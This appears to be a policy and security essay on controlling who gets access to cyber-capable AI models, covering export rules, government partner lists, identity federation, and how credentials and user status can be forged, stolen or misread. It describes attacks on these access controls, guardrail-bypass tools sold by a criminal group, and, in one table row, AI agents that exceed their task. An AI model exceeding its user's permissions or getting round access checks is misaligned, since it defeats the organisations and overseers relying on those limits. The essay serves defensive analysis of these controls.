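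The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's final letter cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. None of these was a commitment to check nationality. Lutnick also reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement, without setting criteria for doing so or offering an appeal.

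### Deemed exports and nationality records

Lutnick's order could apply to people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. Section 734.13(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, an engineer in New York who shows controlled chip designs to a colleague from India on a work visa has exported them to India under this rule.

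US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons under these rules, so a colleague with an Indian passport and a green card would not count as one. This makes direct verification harder, because a lab that collected passports would also need proof of residence status from everyone with a foreign passport.

Sending a prompt to a model probably does not count as an export, because the user receives an answer, not the model's source code or its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers the export rules, had long held that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that the industry relied on. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the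 Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, BIS concluded in the 2011 opinion that a cloud provider did not need deemed export licences for foreign IT staff who could see customers' controlled data. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

The government can argue that access might let a foreign lab extract some of what makes a model valuable. The lab could put huge numbers of questions to the model and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed export rule does not cover the finished program. Rozenshtein also raises the possibility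 that individual answers count as technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. That could justify controls on some answers, but it is a weaker basis for barring every foreigner from asking anything.

Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over the order on June 23. Anthropic instead complied and negotiated, and had its models back in 18 days. However the courts rule, the episode showed that a lab may have to act on a nationality rule long before a judge reviews it.

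Employers often have the information such a rule requires. When a company applies for a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign employee, BIS asks for the employee's passport, visa, work authorisation, résumé, place of birth and details of any other citizenships, along with a technology control plan. Mondaq's *New Guidance for Foreign Employee Export License Applications* adds that employers must tell the immigration service about any need for an export licence when they sponsor certain visas, such as the H-1B for skilled workers.

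A chipmaker will therefore have detailed records. A bank that has never handled controlled technology may have only visa files and the documents new staff used to prove their right to work. The bank probably couldn't answer a question about thirty testers in 90 minutes on a Friday evening, but it could still answer faster than Anthropic could.

Section 1324b of title 8 of the US Code bars employers with more than three staff from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring, recruitment and dismissal. It protects citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents. It allows such discrimination where another law or regulation requires it. Under the export rules, these groups are not foreign persons, so an employer can comply with both.

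A bank can get into legal trouble by simplifying the rules. If it had responded to the June order by recruiting only US citizens for its red team, which the order did not require, a permanent resident it turned down might have had a claim under Section 1324b. That section covers hiring and firing, so it is less clear whether it stops a bank from denying an existing employee one software tool. Other employment laws may apply to that decision.

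### Government lists of trusted partners

A third possibility is for the government to decide which organisations get access. OpenAI took a step in this direction when it released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, on June 26, the same day Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for the organisations on his list. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says the company shared these partners' participation with the government. Press reports described a stronger role for officials. Associated Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) called the partners "approved" by the administration, and The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving access customer by customer.

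OpenAI agreed to the arrangement but did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and businesses. OpenAI has a commercial interest in selling to more customers, but the objection also fits its earlier reluctance to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and it has no obvious reason to prefer that officials decide.

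The government's role appeared to grow in July. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House called participation voluntary, but after what had happened to Anthropic in June, a lab might reasonably have wondered what would follow if it declined.

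Intelligence agencies may know things that neither the lab nor the employer does, such as a company's hidden owners or its ties to a foreign military, and a single government list could apply the same standard to every lab's customers. But the lists that Lutnick and the labs used named organisations, so employers would still decide which of their people get access. Even if officials examined the bank far more thoroughly than Anthropic does, its administrator would still choose the thirty testers and could still add the developer who is not on the team.

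It also gives whoever keeps the list a lot of power. Axios reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change his list "at any time", so a customer could lose access without doing anything wrong. Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already asked about his criteria in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), dated June 18. They wanted to know what standards the department had applied, who could restore access, and whether it had judged other models in the same way. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

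On August 4, the White House met with leading AI companies to discuss a new framework for reviewing models before release. An executive order that President Trump issued on June 2 had directed officials to develop it. Nolan (2026) reported two days after the meeting, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who were briefed. Developers can voluntarily hand over a model for up to 30 days before its release, and "trusted partners" get early access to the most powerful models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that during the review, the developer's own employees would have limited access and there would be detailed logs of who used the model. The officials who wrote the framework therefore did want records of who uses a model at the most sensitive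 stage.

They also kept the list of trusted partners private. Axios could not establish who was on it or whether foreign governments could qualify (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

Critics with very different politics objected to the arrangement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours lighter regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than what the Biden administration had done. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to make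 the decisions, where people could see and question them. Smaller labs and developers of open models told Nolan they worried about losing customers to competitors with government approval.

The government can tell applicants what kind of organisation qualifies, and why it turned them down, while keeping secret the details it has defensible reasons to withhold. Publishing exactly how officials identify a dangerous capability might help people get around the test, and a public list of companies with powerful hacking tools would help anyone looking for an account to steal. Anthropic tells red teams which certificates and reports it will accept, and this does not make its programme noticeably easier to cheat.

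GPT-5.6's restricted release was temporary, but officials still take part in some decisions, such as Anthropic's reviews of Specialized Access applications. OpenAI describes eligibility for Daybreak as its own decision, but that does not rule out the kind of government approval CNBC reported in July.

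## How does a user's status reach the lab, and how can it be faked?

The lab has to learn which of the bank's 40,000 employees is sending a request, no matter who decides which organisations to trust. The bank's login system sends the lab a message about the user, the lab's software matches the message to an account, and the account's role determines how readily the model refuses. An attacker can fake something at each step.

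### From the personnel file to the model

Suppose a tester named Ruth joins the bank's red team. HR records her new job, and the update goes to the bank's directory, a database of employees' accounts and the groups they belong to. A rule or an administrator then adds her to the red team's group. All of this happens inside the bank, before it sends anything to the lab.

Anthropic's *Set up JIT or SCIM provisioning* describes two ways to create Claude accounts automatically for people in the bank's directory. SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) is a standard for copying accounts and groups from one system to another, so it can create Ruth's account before she first logs in. Just-in-time (JIT) provisioning creates the account when she logs in. If the bank uses SCIM and has connected the red team's group to the role with the Red Team grant, Ruth gets the role without anyone at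 Anthropic reviewing her case. She may have to wait, because Microsoft's directory service, Entra, sends changes only every 40 minutes.

When Ruth opens Claude, it redirects her browser to the bank's login page, where she uses her security key. The bank's identity provider then creates an assertion, a signed statement about her account and her login, and passes it to Anthropic. Companies mostly use one of two formats for this. SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language) is older and common in large firms, while OpenID Connect is newer and also common in consumer apps. SCIM only keeps the bank's and Anthropic's lists of users the same, and doesn't log anybody in.

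Accepting another organisation's logins in this way is called identity federation. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US federal agencies, set out what the relying party, here Anthropic, should check. The signature must cover the whole assertion, including who issued it, whom it describes, which service it is for and when it expires. The relying party must also reject reused assertions. If these checks pass, Anthropic opens a session for Ruth with the reduced refusals that her role allows. When she asks for an exploit, that role is the only information from her personnel file attached to her account.

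### What the signature proves

Only someone with the bank's private signing key can produce the bank's signature, and any later change to the message makes the signature invalid. A valid signature is therefore strong evidence that the message came from the bank's system, but not that the message is true. If the administrator adds the thirty-first developer to the red team's group, the identity provider signs the developer's assertion with the same key it uses for Ruth's, and Anthropic's checks give the same result for both.

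The customer also controls what goes into the message. According to authentik's *Integrate with Anthropic*, a set-up guide for one identity provider, Anthropic can read a user's role from a field called "groups" in the SAML message. The customer's administrator fills that field from settings in authentik. The bank might base those settings on its HR records or on an old list that someone typed in by hand, and Anthropic would receive the same value either way.

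A message can also leave out how the bank knows who Ruth is. NIST's guidelines require the identity provider to report how thorough the identity check was and how strong the login was, either in each assertion or in a standing agreement. The provider may state that it makes no claim about either, and then the relying party can't assume even the lowest level of assurance. Anthropic gets some of this information from the bank's application, in which the bank attests to phishing-resistant logins and background checks.

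Even a true statement can go out of date. Suppose Ruth moves to the lending department a year later. With SCIM, her access ends soon after the bank removes her from the red team's group. With JIT, Anthropic doesn't copy group memberships from the bank, so an administrator has to add people to the group in Claude by hand. If lending staff also have custom roles, Ruth stays in the red team's group until an administrator remembers to remove her.

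Once the bank disconnects a departing employee from Claude, they can no longer log in. Under JIT, though, their account stays on the member list until an administrator deletes it. If the administrator removes a JIT user in Claude but not in the bank's own system, the user is added back at their next login. SCIM removes members the directory no longer lists, except the Primary Owner, the account's most senior administrator.

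### Where the person disappears from view

Ruth may want a program to test the bank's code overnight. Anthropic's red teams can't use API keys, so the program has to use workload identity, which gives it its own login.

Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes the steps. The bank's administrator creates a service account, an identity for software that has no email address, password or human login, and sets a rule for which of the bank's programs may act as that account. When Ruth's program starts, the bank's cloud platform gives it a signed token describing the program. Anthropic checks the signature and the rule, then returns its own token, which the program attaches to its requests.

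Anthropic's token lasts an hour by default, and an administrator can set its lifetime anywhere from a minute to a day. It can't last more than twice the time left on the bank's token, except that it always lasts at least a minute. If the bank's token has ten minutes left, Anthropic's expires within twenty.

A copied token therefore soon becomes useless but, like an API key, it doesn't identify Ruth. The lab can see that the service account made a request, but not whether Ruth started the program, a colleague changed its instructions, or anybody will read the results. A rule can also cover every program whose name starts with certain characters, so anyone at the bank who can run a program under such a name gets the same access. Anthropic warns that this kind of login is "only as strong as the upstream identity provider".

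The bank can recover some of the missing information by giving each tester's programs a separate service account and recording who is responsible for each account. OpenAI lets a program that uses Codex act as either a service account or a specific ChatGPT user. If the program used Ruth's account, the records would show her name even if she wasn't there when it ran. When she works at a terminal herself, she can use the interactive login described in Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*, which also avoids a permanent key.

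If the bank uses Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic has an administrator run a command to prove control of the bank's cloud account. Anthropic then turns on the tier for that account or project, and the bank's cloud settings determine which people and programs can use it.

### Five places to attack

"Spoofing" a user's status can refer to several attacks, and a defence against one may not stop another. The table sorts them by the link in the chain that they target. Assertions appear twice because an attacker can forge one or exploit a service that misreads a genuine one.

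| Link | What is false | What the lab receives | Who can best detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | The organisation or its evidence | Convincing documents | The lab, from independent registers |
| Employer's directory | The user's role or identity | A genuine message with false contents | The employer |
| Assertion (forged) | The login | A valid signature made with a stolen key | The lab and employer, by comparing records |
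| Assertion (misread) | The match between user and account | A genuine message from the wrong organisation | The lab |
| Company domain | The connection between an email address and the company | A login from an address with a new owner | The lab or the email provider |
| Credential | The person using it | A genuine login or token | The employer, or the lab if the pattern of use changes |

**False evidence at application.** An impostor could send Anthropic a real testing firm's accreditation. Checking the certificate alone would not expose the fraud, because the certificate would be genuine and its link to the public register would work. Anthropic asks that the name on the evidence match the organisation it is verifying, and that applicants use an account at the organisation's own email domain if it has one. The strength of these checks then depends largely on who controls the domain. A fraudster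 who registers a new company and builds a modest record for it is harder to catch, since the stated purpose may be the only false part of the application.

**A false entry in the directory.** An administrator can put the wrong person in a group, an intruder can take over the administrator's account, or the bank can hire an impostor using someone else's name. The identity provider then sends a correctly signed message based on a false record. Intruders can also invent users. In a December 2020 advisory, the US National Security Agency described attackers who gained enough privileges to create their own keys and identities, including cloud applications that act on a user's behalf. Because these identities were in the victim's systems, an outside service could not have told from the signature that they were false.

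**A forged assertion.** The best-known case of a forged assertion is the 2020 campaign against US government agencies and companies. The US government attributes it to Russia's foreign intelligence service in *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* (2020), published by its cybersecurity agency, CISA. Many accounts name the campaign after SolarWinds because the attackers got into some networks through that company's Orion software, though CISA also had evidence of other routes.

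Inside some victims' networks, the attackers gained control of the certificate that signed SAML messages, so they could forge their own. Krebs on Security (2020) quotes CISA's term for these forgeries, "unauthorized but valid tokens". CISA said the attackers used them to impersonate existing users with full authentication. An intruder who did this to the bank would not need Ruth's security key, because they could forge the message that the bank's system normally sends after she uses it.

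The NSA stressed that these techniques did not reveal a flaw in the design of SAML or identity federation. The attackers had taken over the systems that federation depends on to log users in, assign their privileges and sign the messages. A lab could therefore carry out every check correctly and still admit such attackers.

A forged login may still leave a trace. CISA recommended looking for logins to a service that have no matching event on the organisation's own login servers. A forged login for Ruth would appear in the lab's records but not in the bank's, so one of them would have to share its records with the other to find it.

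A service can misread a genuine login message and connect it to the wrong account, as in the flaw known as nOAuth. Omer Cohen of the security company Descope disclosed the flaw in 2023 (Semperis, 2025). Some applications that accept logins from Microsoft's Entra used the email address in the message to decide which account to open, even though nobody had verified the address. An attacker who had their own Entra set-up and knew the victim's email address could get into the victim's account at such an application.

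Eric Woodruff, chief identity architect at Semperis, another security company, tested 104 applications and found nine that were still vulnerable. In October and November 2025, he tested 38 others and found two more, for a total of 11 out of 142, or about 8%. The later tests covered different applications, so they don't show whether the first nine were fixed. The lower rate in the later tests could easily be chance, since there were only two failures.

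Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft nOAuth Flaw Still Exposes SaaS Apps Two Years After Discovery* (2025) reports Semperis's estimate that at least 15,000 business applications, 10% of more than 150,000, were vulnerable. That percentage is higher than the rate in the tests, and the researchers took their applications from Microsoft's gallery, which may not be typical of the rest. The estimate is too rough to support much of a conclusion about any particular service, but the tests show that a flaw can survive for years after its disclosure.

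If a lab had this flaw, the bank could do almost nothing about it. Multi-factor authentication wouldn't help, because the attacker never logs in through the bank. Woodruff thought customers of a vulnerable application couldn't defend themselves and would find it hard even to detect the attack. The bank would therefore depend on the lab's security, the reverse of the situation with forged assertions.

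**A lapsed or hijacked domain.** In January 2025, Dylan Ayrey of Truffle Security showed that someone who buys a failed start-up's abandoned domain can recreate former employees' email addresses. The buyer can then use "Sign in with Google" to get into services that still recognise those addresses, without needing anyone's old password.

A large bank is unlikely to let its main domain expire. Expiry is more likely for the unused domain of a company the bank bought years ago, or for the domain of a small testing firm that closes. Someone who takes over a domain can also create new accounts. OpenAI's *Managing your tenant in Admin Console* describes a setting that adds people to a company's workspace when they sign in with an email address at a verified domain. The setting does not require single sign-on, and it is on by default for the first eligible workspace that a new Enterprise customer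 creates.

People who join this way get the workspace's default tools. OpenAI advises customers to leave Daybreak out of the defaults and requires single sign-on for Red, so a stranger with a bank email address should not get the red team's access. A customer that includes Daybreak in the defaults has less protection. OpenAI recommends turning off automatic account creation if the company manages its users through SCIM.

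Someone else can use a verified user's credentials. Ruth might lend a colleague her laptop, or a thief might copy a token from a program she runs. In either case, the lab receives a message that is accurate except about who is using the credentials. The bank might detect the misuse if it noticed that Ruth was on holiday, and the lab might detect it if it noticed that her account was suddenly being used on a different kind of target.

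### What each defence leaves open

Email addresses make poor identifiers because they can change hands. OpenAI lets some administrators change a user's address up to 20 times over the life of the account, while Anthropic doesn't allow changes to an account's address. Neither policy prevents the bank from giving a departed employee's address to a new employee with the same name.

NIST recommends identifying a user by both the identity provider that issued the message and the code that provider uses for that person. The relying party must never use the code alone, since two providers might choose the same one. At the top two of its three federation assurance levels, NIST also bans email addresses and employee numbers from these identifiers.

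Used properly, the pair prevents nOAuth, because a message from an attacker's own set-up comes from a different issuer. It should also protect old accounts after a domain changes hands, if the recreated mailbox has a new code. But it won't stop the domain's new owner from opening a new account if the service accepts anyone at the domain. It also doesn't prevent forgery, because an attacker with the bank's signing key can copy Ruth's code into a message as easily as her name.

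Phishing-resistant login protects an earlier step. A security key responds only to the genuine login page, so a fake page can't collect anything an attacker could use on the real one. The key doesn't protect a session already open on an unlocked laptop, or stop Ruth from handing the key to a friend. Attackers who control the signing system can also bypass the login, as the 2020 campaign showed.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. Anthropic's credentials last one hour by default, compared with the seven days it has allowed for API keys in Defense Access. If one of the bank's identity tokens carries a unique number, Anthropic normally accepts it only once, so a thief can't exchange a used token again. But a thief who controls the computer running Ruth's program can keep requesting new tokens, as the program does.

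At NIST's highest assurance level for federation, a forged assertion is not enough to gain access, because the user must also prove to the lab that they have a particular authenticator. One option is a "bound authenticator", such as a security key that the lab registers to Ruth's account. An attacker who had stolen the bank's signing key could forge an assertion in Ruth's name but would still need her security key.

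The process is vulnerable at registration. If Ruth brings her own key, the lab accepts the first suitable key presented, so an attacker who got there before her could register their own. NIST limits the registration session to five minutes and requires the service to notify the user through another channel, such as email. The service can also issue the key itself, after independently confirming that the recipient is the right person.

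A freelancer on OpenAI's entry tier already has to register a physical key. Ruth's work is more dangerous, but she may not have this protection. An Anthropic red team has at most 75 people, so registering a key for each would take little work. Registration would not establish whether someone belonged on the team, though, because the thirty-first developer could register a key too.

NIST requires the two organisations to have a trust agreement, which can be a formal contract, to settle what they expect of each other where technical checks don't. The agreement must define which accounts it covers, how those users' identities were checked, and what level of login the relying party will accept. At the two higher assurance levels, the parties must make the agreement before anyone logs in. NIST also wants them to review it periodically and, if they exchange warnings about accounts, to specify which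 events trigger a warning and what the recipient should do.

Anthropic's application and programme rules do some of this, but an approximate headcount does not define a population in the way NIST intends. A fuller agreement could require the bank to supply a list of members' identifiers and report transfers within a day. The lab could then compare the list with the accounts in the workspace and find the thirty-first account, unless the administrator had also changed the list.

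An agreement also can't stop a dishonest employer from lying. Ansari reviewed twenty ways of governing AI while people are using it, and found that the technology needed for fifteen of them was already in commercial production. This held only if the organisation deploying the model cooperated and its users had low or medium capabilities. NIST also tells services that rely on an identity provider to maintain their own monitoring, because a successful attack on the provider can spread to every service that trusts it.

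### Recording who made each claim

The message about Ruth combines facts from three sources. The bank knows which team she is on, a certification body knows whether she passed its exam, and a server's owner knows whether she is allowed to attack it. If the bank puts all three facts in one signed message, the lab has only the bank's word for them.

NIST describes an alternative, using a medical licence as an example. The identity provider gives the relying party a link to the user's record at the licensing agency, with limited permission to read it, instead of reporting that the user is a licensed doctor. The information about the licence then comes from the agency, but the identity provider is still responsible for linking to the right person's record.

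A genomics standard applies this idea more widely. Researchers often need sensitive genetic data from several institutions, each of which wants to know where they work, whether they are genuine researchers and which datasets they may use. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), an international standards body, developed the GA4GH Passport for this purpose. A Passport is a collection of signed claims called visas. Each visa records one fact, along with which organisation asserted it and when. It can also record the kind of authority behind the claim, and make the claim valid only when combined with another visa.

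The standard distinguishes claims about a researcher by their source, which can be the researcher, a colleague, an organisation's computer records, an official with the power to bind the organisation, or the committee that controls access to a dataset. The institution holding the data decides which sources to accept. For example, it might accept a computer record as proof of someone's employer but require the committee's decision for access to patients' genomes.

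The standard also separates the date of the claim from the date of the signature. This matters because a system can sign a new message every day about a fact nobody has checked for three years.

A Passport for Ruth might contain three visas. The details below are invented, and the standard's existing categories would need some adapting for security work.

| | Team | Qualification | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
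| Claim | Ruth is on the bank's red team | Ruth holds a penetration-testing certificate | Ruth may test the payment server |
| Source | The bank | The certification body | The company that owns the server |
| Authority | An official who can bind the bank | The body's computer records | The person who approves tests |
| Date of claim | 1 December 2026 | 14 March 2025 | 7 December 2026 |
| Expires | 1 March 2027 | 14 March 2028 | 18 December 2026 |
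| Condition | None | None | Valid only with the team visa |

If Ruth moved to the lending department and the bank withdrew the first visa, the third would stop working too, even if the server's owner hadn't heard about the move. Her certificate would remain valid, as it should. The lab could also ask for less information than the table contains. NIST recommends requesting an answer such as "yes" or "no" where that is enough, so the lab could confirm that Ruth is on the red team without learning anything else from her personnel file.

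Setting up such a system for one red team would take a lot of work. Certification bodies and server owners would have to issue signed claims in a common format, and someone would have to check that the Ruth who passed the exam was the Ruth at the bank. An agent that runs hundreds of tests a night might need a new permission for each target. The effort would be hard to justify for Defense Access, where people might only be analysing malware on their own company's computers. The system makes more sense for the highest tiers, starting with the team visa, which requires only the bank's participation.

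A bank official could still sign a false visa for the thirty-first developer, but the bank would then have made a dated claim about a particular person, signed by someone with the authority to bind the bank. At present, the lab receives only the name of a group, and whoever added the developer to it can later call it a clerical error.

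## What goes wrong inside the approved company?

A bank official who vouches for a tester in good faith can still be wrong about who the tester is, what they do with the model, or whether they still need it. Most of the evidence about such mistakes comes from outside the trusted access programmes, partly because they are new.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the most notable misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of it involved Fable or Mythos-class models. This is only mildly reassuring, because Anthropic can report only the misuse it recognises, and a dishonest red-team member's requests would look much like an honest one's.

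| Failure | Cause | Where the evidence comes from | Check most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor hire | A false identity passes the employer's checks | Ordinary employers | Meeting in person; HR, IT and managers sharing what they notice |
| Shared or stolen credential | Someone else uses an approved login or key | A vendor of Anthropic; ordinary AI customers | Tying the credential to one device and to particular models |
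| Misuse by a genuine employee | The tester has another use for the model | Inference from the work | Comparing each target with the written permission |
| Access after a job change | Nobody removes it | Inference from how accounts work | Removal as soon as HR records the transfer |
| Access for too many people | Granting is easier than refusing | Inference from the programmes' settings | Approval by someone outside the team |
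| Agent that exceeds its task | The model goes beyond what its user may do | Safety tests by labs and a government institute | Testing the network limits before each run |

### The new hire who is someone else

North Korea uses thousands of remote IT workers to infiltrate Western companies, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026). The workers apply under stolen identities, and their government takes an estimated 85–90% of the revenue. In July 2026, the FBI, the State Department and ten allied nations issued a joint alert about them (Holland & Knight, 2026).

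The latest official figures come from charges the Justice Department (2026) announced against 14 people on October 13, 2026. The indictment alleges that the workers got jobs at more than 70 US companies from 2019 to about July 2025 and brought in about $3 million. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) lists cybersecurity among the employers' industries, so some of these companies might have qualified for a trusted access programme. An earlier Massachusetts indictment, summarised by Mondaq, alleged that another group used the identities of over 80 people to infiltrate more than 100 businesses.

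Each of these counts covers a single case. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* put the revenue from all such schemes at nearly $800 million in 2024. Even if all $3 million in the October case had come in that year, it would have been less than 0.5% of the total. The indictments give a minimum number of deceived employers, and the true number is probably much higher.

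The workers' methods defeat some of the checks that Anthropic asks employers to make. A background check on a stolen identity returns the record of its real owner. The employer sends a company laptop to an American address, often a "laptop farm", where a paid helper keeps it online while the worker controls it from abroad. Workers now also pay helpers to appear on camera, submit fingerprints and take urine tests. Some then pass the work to freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria for a fraction of the salary. The person named in the personnel file, the person interviewed, the person who collects the salary and the person at the keyboard may therefore be four different people.

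An employer that had hired such a worker could truthfully attest that it runs background checks and that its testers use company-controlled devices.

AI has made these workers harder to spot. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), Anthropic examined a large number of their accounts and found that about 80% of their Claude use was consistent with holding a job. Front-end development (building the parts of a website that users see) made up 61% of the activity, other programming and scripting 26%, interview preparation 10% and back-end development 3%. The workers seemed unable to write code, fix errors or communicate professionally without the model, yet they passed technical interviews and delivered work that satisfied their employers.

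Anthropic found the accounts through public reporting and intelligence from partners, so they may not be typical. The report also came out six months before OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, and it describes ordinary jobs. Still, it shows that good work is weak evidence of a worker's identity. These employers vouched in good faith for people who were not who they claimed to be, and managers had little reason to check again.

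An impostor on the bank's red team could do damage without making a suspicious request. The FBI says these workers almost always take data, because most of them have to record their screens to prove they are working. Those recordings would capture any exploit the model wrote for them.

A direct identity check by the lab would be of limited help, because a helper who appears on camera for the employer could do the same for the lab. The FBI instead recommends combining weak signals, an approach it calls "identity in depth". For example, IT staff might find remote-control software on a laptop, while HR notices that an employee keeps changing bank accounts. Neither fact proves much alone, and the FBI warns that aggressive screening can harm legitimate employees. Because the bank has only thirty testers, it could also have each one collect their security key in person from a colleague who will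 regularly see them on video. A helper could still collect the key, but would then have to keep attending the video meetings.

### Credentials in someone else's hands

The case closest to a trusted access programme involved one of Anthropic's own vendors rather than an approved customer. On April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a small group from a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group located the model by combining this person's credentials with details from another company's data breach.

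Bloomberg broke the story two weeks later, and *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the group still had access. The group had used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, and reportedly avoided offensive tasks so that nobody would notice. Screenshots and a live demonstration are good evidence that the group had access, but the account of how it used the model depends on an unnamed source.

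Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign that the access extended beyond the vendor's environment. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* described the investigation as ongoing, and Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome. It is also unclear whether the contractor's employee shared the access deliberately. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported only that this person seemed to have helped the group in some way.

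A filter that looks for malicious requests would have found little to block, because anyone might ask for a simple website. The vendor or Anthropic would have had a better chance of preventing the misuse by limiting the credentials to the models in the contractor's current assignment, or by tying them to a device that the other forum members didn't have.

Thieves have also taken credentials from ordinary customers. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it now calls Storm-2139. The following February, Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) announced that an amended complaint named the main developers of the group's tools, which bypassed the guardrails on AI services. According to *Storm-2139*, an entry in Malpedia's catalogue of malware and hacking groups, the group systematically collected login tokens from US companies. It used API keys stolen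 from customers of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service to make harmful images, including intimate images of people who had not consented, and resold the access.

Anthropic's September 2026 report shows the same thing happening with cyberattacks. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole AI keys from several victims' software suppliers, then used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Because the theft happened at a supplier, the victim could have lost the key even if its own systems were secure. Anthropic notes that a stolen key hides the thief as well as providing free computing, since the activity appears to come from the key's owner. In another campaign, a hacktivist used only stolen keys for a month, rotating among them so that the traffic blended in with the real owners' traffic.

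Red Team Access blocks the simplest version of this attack by not allowing API keys, but someone could still steal the token that keeps a tester logged in. Criminals have set up websites offering cheap access to AI models and persuaded visitors to install programs that posed as tools such as Claude Code. The programs sent the criminals every login token on the victim's device, including new ones created after the victim reset an account. To stop this, the bank has to find the malicious program, so the malware protection that Anthropic requires for Specialized Access would make sense for red teams too.

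Attackers are particularly interested in restricted models. Anthropic reports that some groups try to reach them through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. One Russian-speaking group tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its keys, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. The group tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed.

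### The genuine tester with another use for the model

Genuine employees are a concern because of the work they do. A red-team member, for example, knows how to use an exploit and has a good reason to ask for one. A background check covers only the past, so it would miss an employee who falls into debt or starts to resent the bank after joining.

Employees can misuse access without malice. Many companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report security flaws, and a tester might use the bank's access to earn a few at weekends. The money can be tempting. One attacker in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. A tester who follows a bounty scheme's rules may not be breaking the law, but the bank vouched for them to do its internal work.

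The bank could catch some of this, such as a scan of a stranger's website, by comparing the target of each job with its written permissions. But a tester might ask for an exploit for the bank's own payment software, which the red team has good reason to test, and later use it against another bank that runs the same software. The model is no longer involved by then, and the attack may come from a computer that neither the lab nor the tester's bank can monitor. To reduce this risk, the bank would have to control the exploit after the model writes it, for example by keeping it on an isolated system that records who copies it.

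### Access that nobody takes away

When someone leaves the bank, IT has an obvious reason to close their account. A transfer like Ruth's is easier to miss, because she still needs to log in and nobody complains about access she no longer uses.

The number of people who keep access after leaving the team depends on how often the bank checks. Suppose 15% of the thirty-person team moves to other departments each year, and the bank reviews access once a year. Each person who moves keeps access for six months on average, so at any time about two people have access they shouldn't (30 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 2.25). With a review every three months, the average falls to about 0.6. An automatic link to HR's records would do better than either, if HR records transfers promptly.

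Removing Ruth might not stop the programs she set up. A program that runs under its own service account could keep scanning every night after her move, with nobody reading the results. The bank therefore needs to either hand her programs over to someone else or turn them off on the day she changes jobs.

An administrator can also give access to people who don't need it, because the labs set loose limits or none at all. Adding a colleague takes only a few clicks, which may be easier than arguing with them about a refusal.

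David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos at the 40 or so companies then in Project Glasswing. Lindner was estimating from outside, and many of those people may have had good reasons to use the model. But even 2,000 users would be an average of fifty per company, so approving a small number of organisations can still give many people access.

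The bank can check whether an administrator is giving out access too freely by comparing accounts with the team list. It doesn't have to wait for the lab to do this, but someone other than the person who added the developer has to make the comparison.

### The manager who wants the work done

The red team's manager knows better than anyone whether the developer would be useful, but also has a deadline that the developer could help meet. The manager therefore has a conflict of interest, even if everyone involved is honest.

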